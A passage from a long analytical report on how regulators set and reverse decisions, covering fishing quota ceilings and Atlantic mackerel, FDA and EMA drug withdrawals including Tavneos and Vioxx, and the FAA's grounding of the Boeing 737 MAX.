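The 2006 law does not account for all of the improvement. A 1996 amendment had already required councils to rebuild overfished stocks, and 21 of the 52 recoveries came before the end of 2010, when few of the new limits were in force. The only stock NOAA declared rebuilt in 2024 was Pacific bluefin tuna, which recovered after international commissions agreed to reduce the catch of young fish. NOAA also moves stocks on and off the lists when scientists revise their methods. Congress applied the rule to every region within two years, so there is no comparison group of similar American fisheries without it.

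Some of the losses were probably unnecessary. If the stock in the example above could support 200 tonnes, crews give up 40 tonnes every year to guard against a danger that does not exist. A committee of the US National Academies reported in 2013 that, according to later assessments, some stocks classed as overfished had not been overfished, so crews had accepted cuts to rebuild stocks that did not need rebuilding. Pacific bluefin recovered ten years ahead of schedule, which could mean that the cuts worked very well or that they were deeper than necessary.

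Waiting to limit catches also lost the industry money. Ocean Conservancy reports that American commercial fishing revenue fell from $9.3 billion in 1988 to $5.3 billion in 2002, in 2024 dollars, and attributes losses in many fisheries to overfishing in those years. Cheaper imports could explain part of the fall, but fewer fish would have reduced catches anyway.

### Pressure that leaves the ceiling in place

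In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring American Seafood Competitiveness*. It directed the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, to consider suspending, revising or rescinding rules that overburden fishing. The department also had to ask every council to propose changes that would reduce burdens and increase production, and a schedule for making them.

A president cannot repeal the 2006 ceiling by executive order, and some of what the order asked for is compatible with it. If boats catch only 120 of the 160 tonnes they are allowed because of outdated rules about nets or closed areas, a council can relax those rules and raise the catch without breaking the limit. But a council under pressure to produce more can legally accept a higher risk of overfishing, stop setting a target below the limit, or choose different scientists when seats on the committee open up.

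NOAA also promotes the industry it regulates. Its 2024 report on fish stocks, written after the order, described work to increase the harvest and expand markets for American seafood. The ceiling matters more at an agency with both roles, because it limits the harm that the pressure to promote can do.

Cuts to fisheries science could weaken the ceiling on quotas without any change in policy. The administration dismissed hundreds of NOAA employees in early 2025, and others accepted offers to leave. NOAA completed 180 stock assessments in fiscal year 2024, and each one depends on people to run surveys, work out the age of fish and build models.

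Relying on an older survey could either reduce catches or leave them too high. The committee in the example might think there was a 30% chance that the true limit was below 140 tonnes, rather than below 160. It would then lower the ceiling, and fishing companies would lose catch because of the missing data, which gives them a reason to defend the surveys. But if the committee simply reuses its last estimate while the stock declines, the council will keep approving a catch that is too high without anyone breaking the rule.

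### Mackerel without a common ceiling

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim through the waters of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) gives these six coastal states scientific advice, but each state sets its own quota. If a country with a fifth of the catch leaves 10,000 tonnes in the sea, it bears the whole loss now and can expect only about a fifth of the later benefit. It may get less if the others catch those fish first.

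For 2026, ICES advised a total Atlantic mackerel catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes, about 70% below the 2025 level. In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes, 71% above the advice. The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it* reported that the European Commission complained that the four had not consulted the EU. According to EUbusiness, EU ministers had set provisional limits for the first half of 2026 in line with the 70% cut.

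Norway, the UK, Iceland and the Faroe Islands presented their deal as a conservation measure. It cut the total catch limit by 48% from 2025, and Norway's fisheries minister still wanted an agreement that included the EU and Greenland, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. A cut that large is a real loss for crews, and the governments might have failed to agree.

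The deal, published in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, gives the four parties 79.45% of the agreed total between them, leaving little for anyone else. Their share is about 237,600 tonnes, so these four alone planned to catch more than ICES had advised for everyone. Each may also exceed its quota by up to 10%, with the excess deducted from its quota the following year.

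Russia, which fishes for mackerel partly in international waters, set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes. Together with the four governments' shares, this brings the planned catch above 299,010 tonnes, even without counting EU or Greenlandic catches. In August 2026 a regional fisheries commission capped the Russian catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, as The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reported. It also barred its other members from refuelling Russian boats that exceed the cap or taking fish from them at sea. The commission can therefore put pressure on a fleet in international waters, but coastal states still control fishing in their own waters.

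On 30 September 2026 ICES advised a mackerel catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, reported this as a 102% increase, made because the spawning stock had risen above the precautionary limit. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) called it an 11% cut. The two figures can both be right if the first compares the new advice with the previous advice and the second compares it with the expected 2026 catch. In that case, boats were expected to catch about 395,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice what ICES had advised.

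The new advice makes the 2026 quotas harder to judge. Crews who followed the 70% cut may have given up more than the stock needed, and the four governments can point out that their 299,010 tonnes is below the figure for 2027. But the governments did not know in December 2025 that the next estimate would be better. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l’Atlantique* (2026) also reported that the stock was still overfished and only slightly better off than scientists had expected.

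British fishermen and processors welcomed the higher figure and called for a wider international agreement (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). European supermarkets also wanted a long-term solution (Sturgeon, 2026, *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*). The governments still had to negotiate the 2027 quota when the advice came out.

The four governments had asked ICES to test a formula in time for those talks. Boats would fish at a fixed target rate as long as the spawning stock stayed above a trigger level. Below the trigger, the rate would fall in proportion to the stock. If the trigger were 4 million tonnes and the stock fell to 3 million, boats would fish at three-quarters of the usual rate. With a quarter fewer fish as well, the catch would be about 56% of what it was at the trigger.

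With a formula like this, ministers would not have to defend each cut separately, much as the American ceiling spares council members from doing so. But no court or council could force the governments to follow it. In their December 2025 deal, the governments recorded only a wish to follow such a strategy "wherever possible", and after 2028 any of the four can leave with 12 months' notice.

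## Withdrawing drugs that the regulator itself approved

An American drug approval has no end date, unlike a fishing quota, which usually lasts a year. A bad approval therefore stays in force until someone withdraws it, and that job usually falls to the part of the FDA that granted it.

### How a drug leaves the American market

A company can stop selling a drug at any time. The FDA can ask it to stop, but the company can refuse. If it does, the agency can propose to withdraw the drug's approval, offer the company a hearing, and then issue an order. Grounds for withdrawal include new evidence that the drug is unsafe, a lack of good evidence that it works, and an untrue statement of a material fact in the application.

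Before approval, a company has to show that its drug is safe and effective. To reopen the question after approval, FDA staff have to produce new evidence that casts serious doubt on the drug, and then the company has to prove its case again. The drug normally stays on sale during the dispute. The US health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, but has done so only once, with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

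A voluntary withdrawal can take effect the same day, whereas contested orders have taken from several months to several years. In October 2000 the FDA proposed, under similar rules for animal drugs, to withdraw approval of Baytril, an antibiotic for poultry. Its maker, Bayer, kept it on the market until September 2005.

Most companies withdraw a drug before the FDA orders them to. Once the agency voices its doubts in public, doctors write fewer prescriptions and lawyers start looking for injured patients. By withdrawing voluntarily, a company avoids an official finding that those lawyers could use in court and stays on better terms with the agency that will judge its next product.

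The threat of an order adds to this pressure only if the FDA can carry it out fairly soon. Suppose a drug earns $10 million a month, and fighting for it would cost the company $150 million in legal fees, extra lawsuits and lost goodwill. If the process takes 30 months, the company earns $300 million in the meantime and has good reason to refuse to withdraw the drug. It would earn only $70 million if the process took seven months, so it would probably withdraw the drug voluntarily.

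### Amgen's refusal over Tavneos

Amgen refused in 2026 to withdraw Tavneos, its drug for a group of rare diseases that inflame the blood vessels. The FDA had approved it in October 2021 based on one trial with 331 patients. The trial compared Tavneos with a steroid and mainly measured how many patients were still in remission after a year.

The FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026) describes how a second analysis changed the results of the Tavneos trial. On 5 November 2019 a contractor locked the database and revealed which patients had taken which drug. Tavneos patients had done better, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, and the trial's limit was one in twenty. Staff at ChemoCentryx, the drug's developer, then picked nine patients for an expert to reassess. The expert reclassified five Tavneos patients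 as being in lasting remission, and the probability fell from 0.1025 to 0.0132. ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only the second analysis.

Five patients, about 3% of the Tavneos group, accounted for roughly a quarter of the 12.5-point advantage that the company reported. Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022 for $3.7 billion according to BioWorld's *FDA proposes withdrawing Amgen’s Tavneos* (2026), maintains that the reassessments corrected real errors. It supports Amgen's case that the expert did not know which drug each patient had taken, but the people who chose the nine patients did know. Their choice could have favoured Tavneos even if the expert was impartial.

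The FDA learned of all this in May 2025 from an expert's report in a shareholder lawsuit. RheumNow's *FDA vs. Amgen* (2026) reported that the agency asked Amgen to withdraw the drug in January 2026 and that Amgen said it had no plans to do so. The FDA formally proposed the withdrawal in April. Amgen (2026) replied in July, asking the agency either to rule in the company's favour or to hold a hearing.

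Tavneos stays on sale until Amgen removes it or the FDA commissioner orders its removal (FDA, *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*, 2026). In November the White House dropped its nominee for commissioner, though analysts expected little disruption to the agency (Gardner, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, 2026).

Europe moved faster, taking about six months. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began its review on 29 January 2026, its committee on human medicines recommended revoking the approval on 25 June, and the European Commission made that binding on 4 August, according to EMA's *Tavneos* (2026). The committee found no reliable proof that Tavneos had a benefit large enough to outweigh its risks, which include fatal liver injury. It recommended revocation without finding that the drug was useless, so the burden of proof was back on the company.

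Both regulators could reverse this approval without much embarrassment, because they could say the company had misled them. The FDA states that the official who recommended approval would not have done so if he had known the facts. But its primary reviewers had opposed approval even without knowing them. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that one of their concerns was limited safety data. The FDA approved the drug anyway and told the company to run a safety study with 300 patients. Four years later the study had enrolled 21, and the FDA did not cite that delay as a ground for withdrawal.

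### Vioxx

Merck started selling Vioxx for arthritis in 1999, and by 2003 the drug was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year. The VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, confirmed that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen, with about half as many serious stomach problems.

VIGOR also found that 20 patients on a high dose of Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, in groups of roughly 4,000 each. With so few cases, the true risk on Vioxx could have been anywhere from 1.7 to 15 times the risk on naproxen, but chance was unlikely to explain the difference. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. For Vioxx to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

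The FDA added the heart attack findings to the label about 18 months after VIGOR appeared, but not in the warnings section. At the time it could not order new wording, so it had to negotiate with Merck. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, later told the Senate that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

In a second trial, Merck compared Vioxx with a placebo instead of naproxen to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and this time naproxen could not explain the result. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, without waiting for the FDA to ask, and its shares fell by more than a quarter that day. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

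Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. The lowest estimate in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (Graham, 2004) is about 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Graham based it on his own study of patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider. The study used the records of 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. When Graham used the risks from Merck's two trials instead, he got 88,000 to 139,000.

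The range is wide because a small change in the assumed risk has a large effect. If patients took a drug for a combined 10 million years, and 0.5% of them would have had a heart attack each year without it, 50,000 heart attacks would be expected even if the drug were harmless. A drug that raised the risk by half would add 25,000, and one that tripled it would add 100,000. Graham's lower figure could be too low because it compares Vioxx with Celebrex, which may carry some risk of its own. The higher figures could be too high if naproxen does protect the heart a little.

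### Graham's complaint about the FDA

Graham's main complaint was that the Office of New Drugs, which approved drugs, also decided what to do if they turned out to be dangerous. The Office of Drug Safety, where he worked, could only try to persuade it. He testified that when he concluded in August 2004 that patients should not take high doses of Vioxx, managers pressed him to change his mind, partly because the FDA was not planning to warn against them. A senior manager called his study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting eight days before Merck withdrew the drug.

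This is one man's account, and FDA officials denied the wider charge that they had been slow to act, as HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) reported. But some managers seem to have treated Graham as an opponent. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* cites a Washington Post report that FDA managers had made anonymous calls to a whistleblowers' group to discredit him.

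Graham also argued that the FDA put the burden of proof in the wrong place. The agency demanded 95% certainty that a drug worked before approving it, which protected patients, but then treated the drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it was not. If a side effect normally affects one person in 1,000 and a drug doubles that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase, and hardly any trials are that big.

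He overstated the point slightly. The 95% rule means that a harmless drug will look harmful no more than about 5% of the time, which is different from requiring officials to be 95% sure of the harm. A looser rule would also raise more false alarms. Among 1,000 harmless combinations of drug and side effect, a 5% rule would flag about 50 and a 20% rule about 200. The VIGOR result met the strict rule, so the statistics were good enough to act on in 2000. The FDA's reluctance therefore needs another explanation, such as Merck's theory about naproxen or the awkwardness of doubting its own approval.

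Still, the case for a ban was less obvious than Graham suggested. In February 2005 a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx back on the market, though Merck never brought it back. Ten of the 32 advisers had ties to makers of this type of drug, and without their votes the panel would have opposed Vioxx's return 14 to 8.

### The proposal for a separate safety office

In 2005 senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a new centre inside the FDA to take over responsibility for drugs once they were on sale. Its director would report to the commissioner and could order studies, new warnings or removal from the market without having to persuade the people who had approved the drug.

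There are good arguments against this. Whether a drug should stay on sale depends on its benefits as well as its harms, and the office that reviewed the original trials knows most about the benefits. An office whose only job is to find harm would get little blame for withdrawing a useful drug, so it would tend to withdraw drugs too early. Two offices might also fail to share information, as the two offshore oil bureaus did before the 1980s.

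The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, proposed a compromise in *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006). The two offices would stay in the same centre but share authority over safety decisions after approval. The report also recommended a fixed six-year term for the commissioner, a fresh review of each new type of drug within five years of approval, and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator.

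In 2007 Congress gave the FDA many of these powers, but it did not create a separate centre or require joint authority. The agency can now order a company to carry out a safety study or change a label, and can fine it for refusing. If they cannot agree on the label's wording, the FDA can impose its own within a few months. With that power in 2000, it could have put a heart attack warning on Vioxx within months of the VIGOR trial. The FDA still often uses labels to address safety risks. In November 2026 it required a warning about a rare eye condition on 12 diabetes and weight-loss drugs, including Ozempic and Zepbound (Coffey, 2026, *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s*).

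The FDA's drug centre has since tried to withdraw several of its own approvals, which is evidence against the idea that it never will. But most of those disputes were about whether a drug worked, after a trial the FDA had demanded. Graham's complaint was about safety problems that another office had found, and there is less evidence since 2007 that the centre will withdraw approvals over such problems.

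### Sale first and proof later

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. This gets drugs to dying patients years sooner, but some will turn out not to work, and the FDA then has to withdraw them from people already using them.

The FDA granted Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth by more than five months. In two later trials the delay was only about one to three months, and none of the trials clearly showed that women lived longer on the drug. The FDA decided that the benefit did not justify side effects such as severe bleeding. Genentech, the maker, unsuccessfully challenged the decision at a two-day hearing in June 2011.

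Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it based on a trial in which 36% of the women who received it gave birth early, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. A larger trial of about 1,700 women found almost no difference. The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in 2019, and 14 to 1 after a hearing in 2022.

A third drug, Pepaxto, treated a blood cancer. Patients who took it in the follow-up trial appeared to die sooner than those on another drug.

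| Step | Avastin for breast cancer | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2008 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
| Disappointing results reach the FDA or the public | November 2009 | March 2019 | July 2021 |
| FDA proposes withdrawal | December 2010 | October 2020 | July 2023 |
| Final order | November 2011 | April 2023 | February 2024 |
| Time from results to order | 24 months | 49 months | 31 months |
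| Time from proposal to order | 11 months | 30 months | 7 months |

Makena also stayed on sale for eight years before anyone knew the result of its second trial. Many American women did not want to risk getting a placebo when they could have the approved drug, so the company recruited mostly in Russia and Ukraine.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and required companies to report on progress every six months. The law also replaced the formal hearing with a shorter process in which the company gets written reasons, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a written appeal.

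Pepaxto was the first drug to go through the new process. It took seven months, a big improvement on 30, but the company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and had little revenue to defend. The reform also did not address the two years the FDA took to propose withdrawal. And it covers only accelerated approvals, so Amgen can still ask for a full hearing over Tavneos, which received ordinary approval.

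### Elevidys under pressure

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. A single treatment costs $3.2 million. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled his own reviewers to approve it in 2023. In 2024, after the drug missed the main goal of a larger trial, he overruled them again to extend the approval to more patients.

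In March and June 2025 Sarepta, the maker of Elevidys, reported that two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment. By then Vinay Prasad, a well-known critic of loose approvals, had replaced Marks. A third death became public in July, that of a man who had received a related Sarepta therapy in a trial. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, and its shares fell by about a third.

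Three days later the company agreed to a pause, saying it wanted to keep a good working relationship with the FDA, whose approval it needed for other products. But on 28 July the FDA let shipments resume for boys who could walk, after investigators concluded that the death of a boy in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy. Prasad, under attack from patients' families and conservative commentators, left the agency the next day and returned less than two weeks later.

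The FDA was under heavy pressure to give way, but the evidence also pointed towards a narrower restriction, since both teenagers who died had been unable to walk. In November 2025 the FDA removed such patients from the label and added its strongest type of warning, for liver failure. It held its position on the patients among whom the deaths had occurred, but the formal decision cost Sarepta less than it seems, because the company had already stopped supplying them in June. Sales were still declining in July 2026, when Sarepta replaced its chief executive (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*), though new competitors may explain part of the decline.

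The change of personnel probably mattered as much as any rule. Prasad could question Elevidys without admitting a mistake of his own, because any mistake in approving it was his predecessor's. A separate safety office is meant to make that kind of questioning possible without waiting for the official who approved the drug to leave.

### Europe's safety committee and the wider record

Europe has tried something close to the Grassley and Dodd proposal. Since 2012, EMA has had a separate safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, alongside the committee that recommends drugs for approval. The safety committee makes recommendations, and the approval committee or a group of national regulators then acts on them. If the approval committee disagrees, it has to explain why in writing.

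The safety committee has sometimes been more willing to impose a loss than the bodies above it. In January 2018 it recommended suspending starch solutions, which hospitals used to treat blood loss, because they raised the risk of kidney damage and death in very ill patients. National regulators kept them on sale with tighter restrictions. The committee recommended suspension again in February 2022, and the European Commission ordered it that May. In the Tavneos case, though, the approval committee led the review and reversed its own advice, while the safety committee recommended closer checks on patients' livers. Europe can therefore act quickly without the safety committee leading.

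European approvals also put more of the burden on companies. A new approval normally needs renewal after five years, and a conditional one, the nearest thing to American accelerated approval, needs it every year. When a later trial failed to confirm the benefits of the sickle cell drug Adakveo, EMA recommended revoking its conditional approval, as Pink Sheet's *EMA Recommends Revoking EU Approval For Novartis’s Sickle Cell Disease Drug* reported.

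A regulator that acts faster can also be wrong. In September 2010 EMA suspended the diabetes drug Avandia over the risk of heart attacks, while the FDA only restricted it. Three years later, after experts re-examined the main trial, the FDA concluded that Avandia was no riskier for the heart than standard diabetes drugs and lifted most of its restrictions. By then most patients had switched to other drugs. EMA held back on Avastin, however, and European doctors could still use it for breast cancer with one form of chemotherapy after the FDA had removed that use.

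Disagreements like these are common. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied prescription medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn over side effects, almost all of them between 1953 and 2013. Only 43 of the 462 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The median delay between the first report of the side effect and the first withdrawal anywhere was six years, and for a quarter of the products the delay was 15 years or more.

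For drugs launched after 1960, the median delay fell to three years, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent improvement from then on. The true delays may be longer, because the study misses the slowest recent cases. A drug launched in 2005, for example, could appear in it only if it was withdrawn by 2013. Doctors now report side effects sooner after a launch, but this has not led to quicker withdrawals.

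Some of the delay came from weak early evidence rather than forbearance. A first report may describe a single patient who fell ill for some other reason, and a regulator who withdrew every drug at that point would leave few on the market. In 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence beforehand was only reports of individual patients. Some of the 462 withdrawn drugs were probably safe enough to keep, but the study cannot show which ones. It also leaves out the dangerous drugs that nobody withdrew.

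African countries withdrew far fewer products than European ones, 63 compared with 309. Some of the drugs may never have been on sale in Africa, but many African regulators also lacked the staff and systems to monitor side effects. Timing differs even among rich countries. The diabetes drug Rezulin came off the British market in December 1997 because it could destroy the liver, but it stayed on the American market until March 2000. Graham told the Senate he understood that its maker was selling about $2 million worth a day in the meantime, which would total roughly $1.6 billion.

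### What patients lose

Patients often oppose a withdrawal more strongly than the company does, and they have serious reasons. A trial measures a drug's average effect, which is zero if the drug helps ten patients in a hundred a great deal and harms another ten just as much. A regulator who withdraws that drug takes something valuable from the ten it helps. At the Avastin hearing, several women told the FDA that the drug was keeping them alive. Some may have been right, but some women with advanced breast cancer live for years without Avastin, and neither the women who testified nor their doctors could tell whether the drug was the reason they were alive.

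Patients with fatal diseases may also reasonably accept risks that a healthy official would not. A boy with Duchenne who loses the ability to walk will not get it back, and that could happen during a year's pause in treatment while the FDA studies liver failure. People with vasculitis also object to losing Tavneos, since the older treatment is often steroids, which can cause diabetes and weak bones. Amgen told Fierce Pharma that it was deeply concerned about patients and doctors who valued access to the drug (*Europe's CHMP reverses endorsement of Tavneos as Amgen FDA hearing looms*). The patients' worry is real, even though Amgen has $3.7 billion at stake in raising it.

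The best answer to these objections is that one patient's access affects other patients. While a doubtful drug stays on sale, few people will join a trial in which they might get a placebo, as happened with Makena. Future patients then have to choose without knowing whether the drug works, and companies have less reason to look for a better one. This argument is much stronger when the drug has failed a good trial than when it hasn't yet had one.

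Regulators can sometimes reduce the loss from a withdrawal without fully reversing it. Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, left the American market in November 2000 because it could cut off blood to the bowel. Patients whose symptoms had kept them at home campaigned for its return, and in June 2002 the FDA allowed it back for women with severe cases, under tight conditions. Graham told the Senate that the agency had stage-managed the return and kept some options from its advisers. He may have been right about the process, but the patients who went back on Lotronex could compare life with and without the drug from their own experience.

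## Grounding aircraft while the evidence is incomplete

Most grounded aircraft fly again, unlike most withdrawn drugs, and American law lets the FAA ground an aircraft on very little evidence. Yet after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, dozens of other authorities grounded it before the FAA did in March 2019.

### The legal tools

The FAA's usual tool is an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect or repair every aircraft of a given design. To issue one, the agency must find an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of that design, but it does not need to know the cause. A directive can forbid flight until the owner complies, as with the MD-11, so each aircraft returns to service separately.

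The FAA can also suspend a type certificate, its approval of an aircraft's whole design. When it suspended the DC-10's certificate in 1979, it wrote that the engine and its pylon "may not be of proper design", according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. The airlines appealed. A judge ruled that the suspension should end within 48 hours, but the FAA appealed to the full National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and kept the jets grounded under a separate ban, as *Blow to DC10 hopes* reported.

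The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with an emergency order of prohibition, which the head of the agency can issue after determining that an emergency affects air safety and requires immediate action. The order lasts until the FAA decides that the emergency no longer requires it. Airlines and others with a substantial interest have 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The agency needed little evidence to act. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cited similarities between the two crashes and the "possibility of a shared cause".

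### The risk estimate after the first crash

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings after takeoff from Jakarta. MCAS forced the nose down, and the jet crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond. It also decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, and expected the work to take until July 2019. In December its engineers calculated that without a redesign, a fleet of 4,800 MAXs would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly if MCAS misfired. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's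 Democratic staff wrote in 2020, called this gambling with the public's safety.

The estimate implies a smaller risk over a few months. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 MAXs flying until July would add up to roughly 250 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the redesign was between 2 and 3%. At $10 million a death, a crash that killed 190 people would do about $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm would be around $50 million. Grounding 400 new jets for that long would have cost far more. FedEx lost $120 million in one quarter from the grounding of a few dozen old ones.

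The FAA was right to wait by that comparison, but not by its own safety target. If a jet flies 3,000 hours a year, the estimate is one crash in about 29 million flight-hours, while the target is one in a billion.

The estimate was probably also much too low. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots react to this kind of failure in four seconds. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of sharing the test with the FAA. If 1 pilot in 10 would have failed, the chance of a crash before July rises to nearly one in four, and the expected harm rises to about $500 million.

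The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. In February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". Capture is an obvious suspicion, because Bahrami had worked between two periods at the FAA for the aerospace industry's trade association, which represents Boeing, but a poor estimate could explain the delay without it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had followed its normal process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday, a security news site. That process relied heavily on engineers' judgement, and the FAA had not updated the underlying order for more than a decade.

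### Certification work that Boeing did for the FAA

The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's engineers did most of the work to show that the MAX met the rules, according to The Columbian. The inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

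Delegation lets the FAA rely on the people who know the aircraft best and spares it from hiring thousands of its own engineers. But those people work for a company that can lose a great deal if they find a problem. In 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the MAX and the older 737 interchangeably. Boeing would also have owed Southwest money if the FAA had required simulator training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA accepted a computer course that it thought would take about two hours.

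Stricter enforcement of the existing rules might not have helped. In a February 2019 draft review, FAA staff examined how the agency had certified MCAS and found no violation by Boeing. The House committee argued that if MCAS complied with the rules and still made the aircraft unsafe, the certification process was at fault.

Congress changed that process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law limits what the FAA may delegate, strengthens its supervision of the company employees who act on its behalf, and covers appeals against certification decisions. The FAA was slow to carry it out. The Senate Commerce Committee complained that a policy on appeals, due within 60 days, took effect only in January 2023. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the inspector general called the agency's oversight of Boeing's 737 and 787 production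 lines "not effective", Flying reported.

In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAXs. These certificates are the final approval for each finished jet. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued some of them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported similar production quality whoever issued them, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing them for all MAXs and 787s.

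This was a sensible trial, though Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the results. It also tested only the easier kind of delegation, checking finished jets against an approved design. The MCAS failure was in judging whether the design itself was safe.

### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China was among the first countries to ground the model. By 12 March, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and others had done the same. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review of the data provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

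Some of the agency's engineers disagreed. According to KTVZ, an Oregon television station, they had recommended a grounding because the two crashes looked alike, and one drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard. Managers wanted better data first. The preliminary flight data the FAA received on 11 March was too rough to compare with the detailed record of the Lion Air crash, AVweb reported.

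On the morning of 13 March, Boeing staff showed Bahrami the two jets' flight paths laid over each other. They also told him investigators had found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS can operate. Bahrami then told Elwell they needed to ground the fleet.

President Trump announced the grounding that afternoon, as Reints (2019) reported in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*. By then the European Union's regulator and at least 42 countries had acted, and Boeing was recommending a suspension, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*.

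FAA managers had a defensible reason to wait for data, since two crashes of the same model can have different causes. But they were waiting for more proof than the law required.

The three-day delay was nevertheless a smaller mistake than keeping the whole fleet flying after the first crash, which exposed far more people to danger for more than four months. Only 74 MAXs were flying for U.S. airlines. Even if the true risk was ten times the December estimate, the chance that one of them would crash in those three days was less than one in a thousand.

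### Twenty months on the ground

The FAA lifted the prohibition on 18 November 2020, but it required the owner of each jet to make design changes, do maintenance work and give pilots new training before the jet could fly. The FAA checked the design changes itself instead of delegating that work to Boeing. In January 2020 Boeing had recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, after spending years trying to avoid it.

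The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT, an Australian radio station. The grounding caused only part of that, because Boeing would have owed compensation to the victims' families anyway. The pandemic sharply reduced air travel from March 2020, so airlines lost less from the last eight months of the grounding than they would have in a normal year.

Some of the extra time was useful. Inspectors found about a dozen places on the MAX where electrical wires were too close together, which in rare cases could have caused a pilot to lose control. Boeing found debris such as rags and tools inside about half of the roughly 400 undelivered jets it inspected, including in their fuel tanks. The FAA could probably have dealt with some of these problems without a grounding, by giving airlines a deadline for repairs.

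The length of the FAA's review did not guarantee its independence. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### Whether the FAA became quicker

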